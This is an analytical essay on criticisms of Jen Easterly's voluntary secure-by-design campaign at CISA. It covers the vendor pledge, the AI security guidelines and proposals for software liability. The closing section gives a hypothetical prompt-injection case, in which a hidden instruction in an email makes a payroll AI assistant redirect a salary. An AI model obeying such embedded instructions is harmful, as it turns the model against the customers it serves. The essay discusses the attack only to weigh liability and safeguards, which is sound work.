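# Criticisms of Jen Easterly's voluntary secure-by-design approach to AI

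## What Easterly asked of software and AI makers

Jen Easterly directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that works to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, from July 2021 to January 2025. She campaigned to persuade vendors of software and AI systems to make their products "secure by design", which means building them to prevent whole classes of security flaw before they go on sale. The campaign relied on principles, guidelines and a pledge, all voluntary. Most of her critics share the aim but doubt that vendors will change much unless the law requires it, and some doubt that CISA could carry out the campaign at all.

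Before joining CISA, which was created only in 2018, Easterly spent twenty years in the Army, where she helped set up US Cyber Command, and then worked at the bank Morgan Stanley. In *Infrastructure Security in the Cyber Age*, a public interview at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute, five days before she left office, she called CISA "a voluntary agency" that succeeds only if its partners trust it. She now heads RSAC, the company that runs a large annual cybersecurity conference, and still campaigns for secure by design.

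### The diagnosis

In *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February 2023, Easterly argued that break-ins by foreign states and criminals are a symptom of unsafe technology products. She said vendors release software with dozens, hundreds or thousands of defects and then issue patches, leaving customers to install them, buy extra security tools and train staff. Customers with the least money and knowledge, such as small businesses and school districts, fare worst. After a break-in, people blame the victim for missing a patch, but Easterly wanted them to ask why the product had needed so many patches.

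Easterly took two ideas from the study of accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described a "normalization of deviance", in which people grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. Richard Cook, a safety researcher, popularised the "accident boundary", the level of risk beyond which an organisation has an accident. Customers spend money to move away from that boundary. But if a product's design keeps them at its edge, no reasonable amount of money or training will move them away, and only the product's designer can help. A vendor can remove a flaw once, while its customers would each have to cope with it separately.

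Easterly's best example of what design can do was memory safety. By her account, about two thirds of known software vulnerabilities come from errors in how a program uses the computer's memory, which older languages such as C and C++ allow and newer ones such as Rust largely rule out. Google had reported finding no such flaws in Android's Rust code. She also compared how many people use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Apple, which makes it the default, reported that 95% of iCloud users had it on, while Twitter reported under 3% of its users and Microsoft about a quarter of its enterprise customers. The gap is very large, though the services differ in too many ways for the default setting to explain all of it.

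Three of CISA's technical staff acknowledged in an April 2023 post that none of this was new. They listed reasons why the industry had not already changed (customers' demand for new features, unvetted third-party components, the need to keep old products working) and said that economic incentives contributed to all of them. Easterly explained how these incentives work in *The End of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so vendors compete instead on price, convenience and being first to market. She called unsafe design "a rational business choice" because courts rarely hold vendors liable and there is no enforceable security baseline.

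That premise is awkward for a voluntary programme because, if insecurity pays, a vendor that agrees to improve its security takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. Easterly's critics largely agree with her about these incentives and disagree mainly about how much persuasion can do to overcome them.

### Three principles

Easterly set out three principles for vendors in the speech, and CISA developed them in a white paper it issued with nine other American and foreign agencies in April 2023.

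Easterly asked vendors to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. This includes making products secure by default, with the protective settings already on and at no extra charge. She wanted the basic price to cover features that protect a user's identity, log evidence of a possible intrusion, and control access to sensitive information.

Easterly also asked vendors to practise "radical transparency", her term for publishing data on their flaws, their practices and their customers' use of security features. She praised Twitter and Microsoft for releasing their login security figures even though they were poor. She wanted vendors to let outside researchers report flaws without fear of a lawsuit and then discuss those flaws publicly. She also promoted the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw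 affects software they use.

Under the last principle, leadership from the top, executives should treat security as a business goal and publish a roadmap for reaching it. CISA's staff had seen too many security decisions fall to people low in the organisation. They wrote that executive "buy-in" was not enough and that executives had to give the order themselves.

Transparency has the strongest case for working without a law, because the market failed when buyers could not tell which products were safer, and buyers who can tell are able to pay for the safer one. Vendors are harder to persuade on ownership, since they give up revenue when they stop charging for security features. Putting the chief executive in charge of security leaves that pressure in place, because the chief executive still answers to the same shareholders.

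Easterly did not present the principles as sufficient. In the same speech she called for the government to use its purchasing power, described regulation as one tool but "not a panacea", and asked for legislation on software liability.

### The comparison with cars

Easterly took the title of her speech from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which the consumer activist Ralph Nader attacked American carmakers. She said that for the first half of the twentieth century, the conventional wisdom was that bad drivers caused car accidents. Attention later moved to car design, she said, and today nobody would buy a car without seat belts or expect to pay extra for them. In a later post on CISA's website, *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, she wrote that software is still in its "before seat belts" era, and that car-safety reform succeeded only when the public demanded safer cars.

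The public did demand car safety features, but it took an act of Congress to require them. The University of Delaware Library records that a report of 49,000 road deaths in 1965 and Nader's book fuelled popular calls for action, and that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors at first resisted. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to set safety standards starting with the 1968 models. Daugherty, in a history of Nader's campaign, concedes that lap belts and padded dashboards might have become standard anyway, but later. Nader (2006), in *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, emphasised that the industry had to meet mandatory federal standards for the first time. Clayton and Anderson write in *Standardisation and Certification* that carmakers spent decades competing to decorate cars with chromium instead of fitting seat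 belts, until governments took action, and that Europe followed with mandatory safety testing and a directive on product liability.

So the history she chose is mostly one of regulation and liability. *Insecure at any speed*, an Open Source North conference talk on CISA's programme, drew the obvious conclusion that voluntary controls will not be enough. But Easterly had said at Carnegie Mellon that regulation played a significant role in making cars safer, and she used the lawsuits over Takata's defective airbags to argue for liability. Her later post is more vulnerable to the objection, because she goes from public demand to safer cars without mentioning the 1966 Act.

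The software industry's trade group, BSA, disliked the comparison for the opposite reason. Its *Rules of the Road?* (2023) objected that other drivers do not try to unbuckle your seat belt, whereas states and criminal gangs try to disable software defences millions of times a day. It also pointed out that carmakers charge extra for newer safety features such as blind-spot monitors, and argued that a government list of required features would turn security into a checklist and slow innovation. BSA is right about attackers, and they limit what any design can achieve. But this weakens Easterly's argument less than it first seems to, because so many attackers rely on old, avoidable mistakes. She noted that 10 of the 13 software defects that the research organisation MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 were still on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

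Scale is a more serious difference. *Secure by Design Delusions*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article by a former CISA fellow who admires Easterly, compares roughly 12 to 15 major carmakers with hundreds of thousands of software suppliers, some of them one person with a laptop. Around 97% of commercial code bases also contain open-source components, often from anonymous contributors. This is a problem for regulation as well as for a pledge, because an inspector could visit 15 carmakers but not hundreds of thousands of software suppliers.

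### From software to AI

Easterly was applying the argument to AI within three months of the Carnegie Mellon speech. CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the 'most powerful weapon'* reported that she told an audience at Vanderbilt University in May 2023 that the consequences of putting speed before security had so far been "pretty steep but not existential", and that AI was different. She also said she favoured "smart use of regulation". CIO Dive reported that at another event that month she blamed the technology industry for putting speed to market and features ahead of security, and warned against making the same mistakes with AI.

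These warnings mix two separate worries. One is that people will use AI to do harm, for instance to plan a cyberattack or build a weapon. The other is that attackers will break into AI systems or manipulate them. Secure by design mostly addresses the second, so a company could protect its model perfectly against intruders and the model could still help a customer commit a crime.

In the post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, CISA specialists Lai and Spring made the agency's case for extending the programme to AI. They argued that AI is a type of software system, so ordinary security practice applies to it, and complained that AI engineers had been skipping that practice. They wanted developers to use memory-safe languages when handling model files, to give flaws in AI systems the same public identifiers as other software flaws, and to list models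 and their data in software bills of materials.

Lai and Spring conceded that some problems are specific to AI. An attacker can craft an input that makes a model misclassify what it sees, so that a car misbehaves on the road or a security camera misses an object. They argued that such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can do it just as well by breaking into the computer it runs on. That is a good reason to fix ordinary software flaws first, but a weaker reason to think the same programme will work for both kinds of problem. Programmers have long known how to prevent many of the ordinary flaws, while Lai and Spring offered no comparable fix for hostile inputs and acknowledged that some best practices for AI were still being developed.

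*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a 20-page document that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published in November 2023, is the fullest statement of what AI makers should do. The NCSC led the work, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the document, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The agencies reasoned that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge an AI system's risks, so providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users what they are accepting.

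At the design stage, a provider should first confirm that the task needs AI. It should then assess how someone might attack the system and what the consequences would be, treat third-party models as untrusted code, restrict the AI's access to files and outside systems, and require users to opt in to riskier capabilities. During development, it should vet its suppliers, protect its models, data and prompts, and document where the training data came from and how the system may fail. It should also track its technical debt, the shortcuts engineers take for quick results that create more work later. The agencies expected a lot of this debt in AI because development moves so fast.

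Before deployment, a provider should protect both the model and the interface through which outsiders query it, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by asking it enough questions. The provider should release the system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack it, and should give customers audit logs at no extra charge. Once the system is running, the provider should monitor inputs and outputs for signs of attack, send updates automatically, test major updates as if they were new versions, and let researchers look for and report flaws.

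The list is sensible but not binding. The Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and mostly general, one of a series of government AI initiatives, few of which "carry teeth". Much of the text also depends on words such as "appropriate" and "where possible", which the provider gets to interpret. The agencies set no deadline and required no outside check.

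Easterly thought the agreement mattered anyway. She told Reuters it was the first time so many countries had affirmed that AI should not just be about "cool features" and getting to market quickly. *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* (Ljunggren, 2023) reports a second interview, in which she said the world had come to accept products full of vulnerabilities that customers must patch, and "We can't live in that world with AI." She added that the agencies had done as much as they could "at this point in time". That may well be true, since Congress had made little headway on AI law, but it is a modest defence given how serious her warning was.

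The guidelines seem to have drawn very little criticism. One exception is the SiliconANGLE news report *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), which called them "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" restating long-held precepts. Lai and Spring could fairly reply that AI engineers were neglecting those precepts. Nearly all the published criticism of Easterly's approach concerns software in general, and its application to AI rests largely on CISA's own claim that AI is software.

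Critics complain that vendors face no penalty for breaking their promises to do better. The software firm Sonatype, in *A Demand for Real Consequences*, wanted manufacturers held accountable for inaction. Critics also say vendors face little legal liability when an insecure product harms a customer, a gap that Easterly herself asked Congress to close. They add that CISA may have been too weak for the task, because it could persuade vendors to build safer products but not compel them to.

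## Whether pledges and public disclosure changed vendors

On 8 May 2024, 68 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, signed CISA's Secure by Design Pledge. Unlike Easterly's principles and the AI guidelines, the pledge had a deadline and a public list of signatories, so it is the best evidence of what persuasion achieved.

### What vendors promised

Vendors that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise "a good-faith effort" to work towards seven goals over the following year. They should get more customers to use multi-factor authentication and install security patches, and give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as logs. They should also cut down on default passwords (the same factory-set password in every copy of a product) and reduce at least one whole class of flaw. Finally, they should publish a policy protecting outside researchers who test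 their products, and file prompt and complete entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Each vendor decides how to pursue the pledge's goals and which products to start with. If it makes measurable progress on a goal, it should describe that progress publicly within the year. If it makes none, CISA only encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what got in the way. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA says it "does not enforce nor verify" adherence.

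Industry helped write the pledge's terms. Jim Richberg of the firewall maker Fortinet, who co-led the drafting for industry, described the process in *Design vs. Default* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 5 December 2024. He testified that CISA insisted companies sign up to all seven goals instead of picking the easy ones, but that it was "not mandatory that you make progress on them". The drafters considered requiring phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication but decided this would be too hard for small companies. When the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked whether a minimum security standard shouldn't itself be secure, Richberg replied that any second proof of identity is better than a password alone. He was right, but his account also suggests that the drafters chose the requirements partly based on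 who would sign.

The pledge covers enterprise software, which is sold to organisations, but not consumer or physical products. None of its seven goals mentions AI. CISA had said in October 2023 that some of its secure-by-design recommendations might need changing for AI, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023), but the pledge contains no such changes. A vendor that sells an AI product to businesses therefore promises better login security and logging, but nothing about stolen models, tampered training data or hostile inputs. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, was among the first companies to sign, according to CISA. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 267 names in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*.

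### One goal, from promise to report

The terms of the multi-factor authentication goal are loose enough that a vendor could report progress before any customer logs in more safely. A vendor promises to show that it has acted to "measurably increase" use of this protection across its products. As evidence, CISA accepts adoption figures, a blog post about turning the protection on by default, or participation in forums on authentication standards if the vendor explains how this will lead to progress.

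Some vendors did far more than that. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* collected results from five of them after six months. AWS had begun requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, and said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled for the first time since April 2024. Microsoft had begun requiring it for users of Azure and other cloud services. Okta, which sells login systems, reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used it and set a target of 100%. These are real improvements that reach many people, but the figures are hard to compare because AWS didn't say what share of its customers had newly enrolled, and its count began before it signed the pledge.

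Other reports are less informative. In *One year update to signing CISA's Secure by Design pledge*, the software company Chainguard quoted the goal, which concerns its products, but then described enforcing multi-factor authentication on its own internal accounts. That is good practice, but it does not address the goal. Bugcrowd (2025), a company that connects vendors with outside researchers, listed its status on the goal as "Compliant", although the pledge sets no standard to comply with.

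Vendors that publish no progress report stay on CISA's list of pledge signatories. Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser who helped lead the programme, explained why in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. CISA wanted the public to see which companies had failed to follow through, so it would keep their names up and build a web page linking to the other companies' reports, which would make any company's silence "evident". Cable also planned for a civil-society organisation to review progress independently, because CISA did not want to be both convener and judge.

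Embarrassment was thus the only penalty, and the web page was poorly suited to causing it. In June 2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies. To find the signatories that had not reported, a customer would have had to compare that page with the list of signatories, and would have wrongly included some that had. Bugcrowd, for example, had published its report in April but was not on the page.

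### Signing, reporting and safer products

Companies signed the pledge readily, with the count rising from 68 to 248 in six months and passing 250 by the December hearing. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported some 300 signatories in April 2025, as the programme's two leaders left the agency, although CISA's own list had only 267 names that September. Richberg suspected that signatories accounted for most American IT by sales. An executive at Trend Micro, itself a signatory, called them "a very small fraction" of the world's developers. Both could be right, since a few large companies sell much of the software.

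Far fewer companies reported results than signed the pledge. After six months, Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports showing measurable progress, or about 6% of signatories. He was pleased with their depth, and every signatory still had at least six months left. Bugcrowd warned of "a troubling accountability gap" that could turn the pledge into a checkbox exercise, though it had a commercial interest in vendors trying harder because it sells services that help them meet one of the goals. By June 2025, the first 68 companies had reached the end of their year, but only five of them were on CISA's page of reports. The page was incomplete, so the true figure is higher, but nobody seems to have established by how much.

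It is even harder to tell whether products became safer. Several vendors had met some of the goals before they signed. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy, Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users, and AWS said on the day it signed that it was "well aligned" with the pledge. Companies that already follow good security practices have the most to gain from publicly promising to continue them. Vendors also assess their own progress. Sophos told The Record that it had achieved the core requirements of all seven goals, but in July 2025 it said it had not fully realised every one, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*.

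Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and no published study appears to have made that comparison. A simple before-and-after count could be misleading. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found that 20 of the 40 large companies in Germany's DAX share index offered outsiders a way to report security flaws in 2023, and that 37 did by January 2025. The study was not about CISA's pledge, and new European cybersecurity rules were on the way. If those companies had signed the pledge, CISA could easily have credited it with the increase.

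Counts of flaws also do not show whether the pledge changed vendors. In the first three months of 2025, the CVE catalogue gained several hundred new entries for cross-site scripting and SQL injection, according to SC Media's *CISA's Secure by Design Principles, Pledge, and Progress* (2025). In both, an attacker inserts commands into a program through ordinary input, and developers have known the standard defences since the early 2000s. That is a dismal record for the industry, but the count covers the whole market, not just signatories. CISA also warns that a vendor's count may rise at first because the vendor is looking harder and reporting more. A fair test would have to follow particular classes of flaw over several years.

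### Whether being voluntary helped

Some of the criticism at the December hearing came from people who liked the programme. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, commended CISA for launching it and was pleased that so many companies had signed. But he called it "a voluntary program with no enforcement mechanism" and wanted Congress to examine the limits of relying on such programmes to secure technology used by hospitals, communications networks and federal agencies.

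Srinivas Mukkamala told the subcommittee, "We can't afford good faith in safety." He had been chief product officer at Ivanti, one of the pledge's first signatories, whose products hackers had exploited in a series of attacks. Mukkamala recalled that the Department of Homeland Security had started another voluntary programme, Build Security In, in 2005, and that vendors had promised to follow it too. Twenty years later, he said, the industry was still having the same conversation. His account is some of the best evidence against the pledge, although Build Security In may have been easier to ignore because it had no named signatories or deadlines.

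Garbarino disagreed. He said the initiative "has worked because it has been voluntary", since companies could make changes at a speed that suited their business, and he feared that the government would lose their cooperation if it imposed mandates. His evidence that it had worked was mostly the 250 signatures. The voluntary approach surely helps explain why companies signed, but a law would apply to them whether or not they signed anything.

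His point about cooperation is stronger. CISA held monthly technical meetings where signatories' engineers described their progress and problems, under rules that kept their remarks anonymous. About 150 people usually came. Cable saw norms shifting at these meetings. Several companies, including Microsoft, committed to filing CVE entries for flaws in their cloud services even when customers had nothing to patch, which goes beyond the pledge. Engineers might well be less frank if CISA could fine their employers.

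This goodwill had limits. In December 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, objected to CISA's list of "bad practices" in software, which was only guidance (Livesay, 2024, *Tech group urges CISA to focus on operationalizing software guidance*). By April 2025 companies had been urging CISA to scale back its campaign, according to *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (TechCentral.ie, 2025). If some vendors resist even advice, they may cooperate only when CISA asks little of them.

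The hearing also produced a rough comparison with binding law. Shane Fry, whose company RunSafe works with makers of industrial control systems, said those manufacturers had mostly been discussing how to become secure by design until the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act came into effect, when they assigned engineers to the work. This is one executive's impression, and the pledge excluded physical products, so these manufacturers had never been asked to sign it. Still, by his account, they responded more to the EU's law than to the same message from the US government.

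Garbarino later asked the witnesses in writing which of the pledge's measures their companies had already adopted and whether customers were now demanding more security. The committee had received no answers when it published the transcript.

### CISA's own advisers

Two months before the hearing, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, had questioned whether the market would reward vendors for security. An Apple executive chaired the group that studied the question and a Google executive was a member, so the doubts came partly from within the industry. The committee's *Secure By Design* (2024) credited the programme with raising awareness but reported that six months of study had challenged some of the group's own beliefs.

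The group questioned the idea that customers abandon companies after a security failure. It noted that SolarWinds, whose software was at the centre of a huge cyberattack in 2020, had over 300,000 customers at the time and still had over 300,000 four years later. Target lost 40 million card records in 2013 and remained one of the ten largest retailers in the United States. Customers may stay because switching is expensive, they do not look closely at what happened, or they persuade themselves that a company will be more careful after a breach. The group concluded that warning vendors about lost business "is not enough of an incentive".

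The group also examined the claim that fixing flaws early saves money. Many articles repeat that a repair is 100 times cheaper at the design stage, and the group traced this figure to an IBM study that could not be found and a 1988 claim with unclear cost factors. It still thought early repair was probably worthwhile, but could not say how much a company should spend on it.

At a meeting Easterly attended, the group found that private companies "by themselves, had little economic incentive" to make their technology more secure by design, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *October 11, 2024 Meeting Summary* (2025). The group's examples of loyal customers are weaker evidence than they seem, because it picked companies that had survived, leaving out those that had not, and because Target sells groceries and clothes, not software. The group recognised that it lacked good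 data and recommended a three-to-five-year study.

### Easterly's reply

Easterly wanted a liability law, and she also thought customers could give vendors the incentive they lacked to make software safer. "Software won't get safer until we demand it," she wrote. She expected radical transparency to show buyers which vendors took security seriously, and CISA gave buyers questions to ask before a purchase. She expected software companies to come to see security as part of their identity as more buyers chose safer products.

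Disclosure can inform buyers only if they know it exists and can compare vendors. Richberg told the House Committee on Homeland Security that few of the executives he spoke to at major companies had heard of secure by design. The pledge lets each vendor choose what to measure, so even a diligent buyer has to compare AWS's count of new enrolments with Okta's percentage of administrators and a one-word assurance from Bugcrowd. The advisory committee wanted the public to have a guide to which technologies were safer than others, but CISA does not endorse products. CVE entries are the most promising exception because they follow a common format and outsiders can check whether they are complete, though they are more useful to specialists than to buyers such as school districts.

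Buyers who understand the information must also be able to act on it. Richberg was hopeful that they could. Nearly all the executives he told about the pledge were interested in considering it when choosing a supplier, and most major categories of software had at least one signatory. Patrick Tiquet of the security company Keeper told ISMS.online that the pledge will "morph into a basic expectation" if customers insist on it and check that vendors follow through. The checking is essential because buyers learn less about a vendor from its signature as more of its rivals sign.

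However, many buyers have no real choice. Experts interviewed for The Record's *The struggle for software liability* said that few companies have any leverage over the software giants and few know enough about security to make demands. The software industry replies that customers already hold vendors to account and can negotiate security terms in their contracts. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disagreed, citing as counterexamples a couple of providers of VPNs, which companies use for remote access. Switching vendors can be even harder for a factory or power plant, where Fry said a purchase can lock the buyer in for 20 or 30 years. Customer demand probably works best when the customer is large, technically skilled and free to leave, which generally doesn't describe the small businesses and schools Easterly most wanted to protect.

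On the day the pledge began, when companies had done no more than sign it, CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, said that secure by design had "kind of entered the ethos of these companies", according to Axios' *Big Tech companies sign CISA pledge to improve security practices* (2024). Okta provided better evidence later that year, when it said that working on the pledge had led it to find exceptions to its own default settings, which it then planned to close. Along with the new habit of cataloguing cloud flaws, this suggests that engineers can change a company's practice by sharing information with their peers, whether or not customers notice. This route is more modest than the one Easterly described, and companies that already care about security are the most likely to take it.

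### AI companies' promises to the White House

The closest evidence for AI comes from eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These were separate from CISA's pledge, though seven of the 16 companies or their subsidiaries signed both. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team discussed the scores on which they differed.

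The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to obtain the model. The three indicators were whether a company described its security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score on these was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

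A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of security, not that the company had none. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such details, and a full description of how a company guards its model could help a thief. Some of the 16 were also not mainly model developers. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for low scores on the other security commitment, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A company that offers rewards for this has good reason to advertise them, yet the average score was 34% and half the companies scored zero.

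The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspected that these companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The same problem applies to CISA's signatories. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise promises and a public report from each company six months after signing. CISA's pledge had more specific goals and asked for reports, but most signatories' progress was still unclear.

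The individual indicators cast some doubt on Easterly's hope that transparency would lead to security, because companies were most open about what helps them sell. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, but only Anthropic disclosed a programme for dealing with insider threats.

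## Whether liability would work better, and why Congress has not enacted it

Liability would make an insecure product expensive for its vendor even if buyers could not tell it was insecure. Vendors can usually avoid that expense now because nearly every software licence contains a liability disclaimer, which denies or caps the vendor's responsibility for harm its product causes. In May 2023, Easterly objected that consumers had to wade through "seventeen pages of legalese" to learn about these disclaimers (Mitchell, 2023, *Easterly discusses efforts on software security*).

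### What a disclaimer costs the customer

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reported that Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike said its liability to Delta was capped in the single-digit millions, according to CyberScoop's *Easterly: Cybersecurity is a software quality problem*. If that cap holds, Delta will recover at most about 2% of its net loss.

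Delta sued in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had released the update to every customer at once with hardly any testing. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. She noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error.

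Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasized that the judge had let "much of" the lawsuit proceed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that she had dismissed claims including product liability and had suggested that the contract would cap any damages. The cap matters more to Delta than the number of claims it has left. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence, so almost two years after the outage no court had decided who should pay.

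Stranded passengers did worse when they sued. According to a CrowdStrike press release, a federal court dismissed their class action because federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services, even claims against a software company. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026 (Fifth Circuit, 2026). A ban on disclaimers would not have helped these passengers, because airline law blocked their claims.

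The customers may not have borne the whole loss. United Airlines' insurer told a court that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, though the insurer was trying to avoid paying. CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters by the end of April 2026. But it described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and fully insured in its March 2026 annual filing. The outage was costly for CrowdStrike, but little of that money seems to have gone to customers through settlements.

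The CrowdStrike case involved no attacker, which makes it simpler than most security failures. Progress Software is a more typical example. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in its MOVEit file-transfer product, and the breaches affected more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress had so far escaped liability for its customers' losses and intended to collect the full $15 million from its cyber-insurance policy. Progress did face a class action for negligence and breach of contract.

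### The 2023 proposal and Easterly's support for it

The Biden administration proposed to change this in Strategic Objective 3.3 of its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. According to *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023), the proposed law would stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract and set a standard of care, the level of caution below which a vendor can be held responsible for harm. It would also give a safe harbor, or protection from liability, to vendors that take reasonable measures to secure their products.

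Each part depends on the others. If vendors could still disclaim liability, they would contract out of the standard of care. Without a standard, nobody would know which flaws a vendor had to pay for. The safe harbor protects careful vendors from being ruined by one missed bug.

Easterly had asked for the same package days earlier in her Carnegie Mellon speech, calling for legislation to prevent disclaimers of liability, create a safe harbor and set higher standards of care for software in specific critical infrastructure. She repeated the request for a liability law to a House committee in January 2024. At the Black Hat security conference that August, she said Congress could have "a transformative impact" by creating a liability regime. Mitchell (2024), in *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime'*, reported that she made this appeal while promoting the pledge, so she evidently saw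 the pledge and liability as complementary.

In her Foreign Affairs essay, published after she left office, Easterly was still complaining about the lack of liability. Jack Cable, who had helped lead the programme at CISA, also argued for shifting liability to manufacturers in his conference talk *The Product Security Imperative* (Cable, 2025). Critics who say that the pledge needed a law behind it therefore mostly agree with the people who ran it, but they can still object that CISA spent its effort on the part that vendors found easiest to accept.

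### How Dempsey's proposal would work

Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity lawyer at Stanford, wrote the most developed answer to what a vendor should be liable for, which he explained in the podcast interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024). Existing law offers several starting points, but each leaves open how secure is secure enough. The implied warranty that goods are fit to sell covers sales, but vendors license most software, and a seller can cancel the warranty with the words "as is". Negligence and product liability both depend on what is reasonable, and a jury that finds a product unreasonably dangerous does not explain why. Dempsey feared that courts would take decades to work out a usable rule case by case.

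His proposal, *Standards for Software Liability*, starts with a list of perhaps a few dozen well-known mistakes that vendors must not make. For other flaws, courts would apply the design-defect test they already use for cars and toasters. A customer would have to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous because the vendor had rejected a reasonable alternative design that cost little more. The safe harbor would protect vendors that followed sound development practices from liability for unexpected flaws that are hard to detect.

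Suppose that a group of clinics pays $50,000 a year for payroll software, and that criminals break in, steal its staff records and shut down its systems, at a cost of $4 million. The contract limits damages to one year's fees. Today the clinics would probably recover $50,000 at most. Under Dempsey's proposal the cap would no longer protect the vendor, and the result would depend on how the criminals got in:

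- **Through a default password.** This is on Dempsey's list of forbidden mistakes, so the vendor would be liable almost automatically.
- **Through a design that locked every clinic's records with the same digital key.** If that isn't on the list, the clinics would have to show that separate keys were practical and cheap. They would probably win.
- **Through an obscure bug that appeared only when two rare events coincided.** If the vendor had reviewed and tested its code properly, the safe harbor would protect it, and the clinics would bear the loss.

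The clinics would sometimes still lose, because Dempsey wanted vendors to remove unreasonable risks without making them liable for every flaw. The proposal gives vendors the strongest incentive to fix the old, avoidable mistakes that Easterly complained about.

The safe harbor is the hardest part to write. In one approach to secure development that Dempsey described, the vendor identifies its own risks, addresses them and documents what it did. But a vendor that underestimates its risks can then justify weak protection. He found no existing framework definite enough to use as it stood. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the obvious body to write a better one, but the legal scholar Bryan Choi argued on a Lawfare podcast that its history in setting information technology standards gives reason to doubt that it can.

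### When the product is an AI system

Now suppose the payroll vendor adds an AI assistant that reads the clinics' email and can change employees' bank details. A criminal sends an email containing a hidden instruction to redirect a doctor's salary, and the assistant carries it out. Engineers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is reading as one run of text and cannot reliably separate them. Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but they have no complete fix.

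A rule against selling models that outsiders can manipulate would therefore ban every language model. Dempsey's lawnmower example suggests a better approach. A lawnmower needs a spinning blade, so the safety standard he described requires a control that stops the blade within three seconds. The floor for AI could likewise limit the damage when attackers do fool a model, for instance by requiring a person to confirm the change before an assistant redirects wages.

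The test for defective design would work similarly. The clinics would argue that the vendor should have given the assistant less power or required confirmation. That argument is strong for bank details but weaker for a product whose whole appeal is that it works unsupervised, because each confirmation takes away some of what the customer paid for. A court would have to decide how much convenience the vendor should have given up.

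Dempsey's safe harbor fits AI less well because he designed it for flaws that careful vendors fail to find, and every AI developer already knows about prompt injection. Congress would have to decide whether to protect a vendor that took every known precaution against a weakness it knew it could not remove. Protecting the vendor would leave customers to bear the remaining losses. Without that protection, vendors might have to raise prices to cover the losses or keep their assistants away from sensitive tasks, which might be the right outcome for some assistants.

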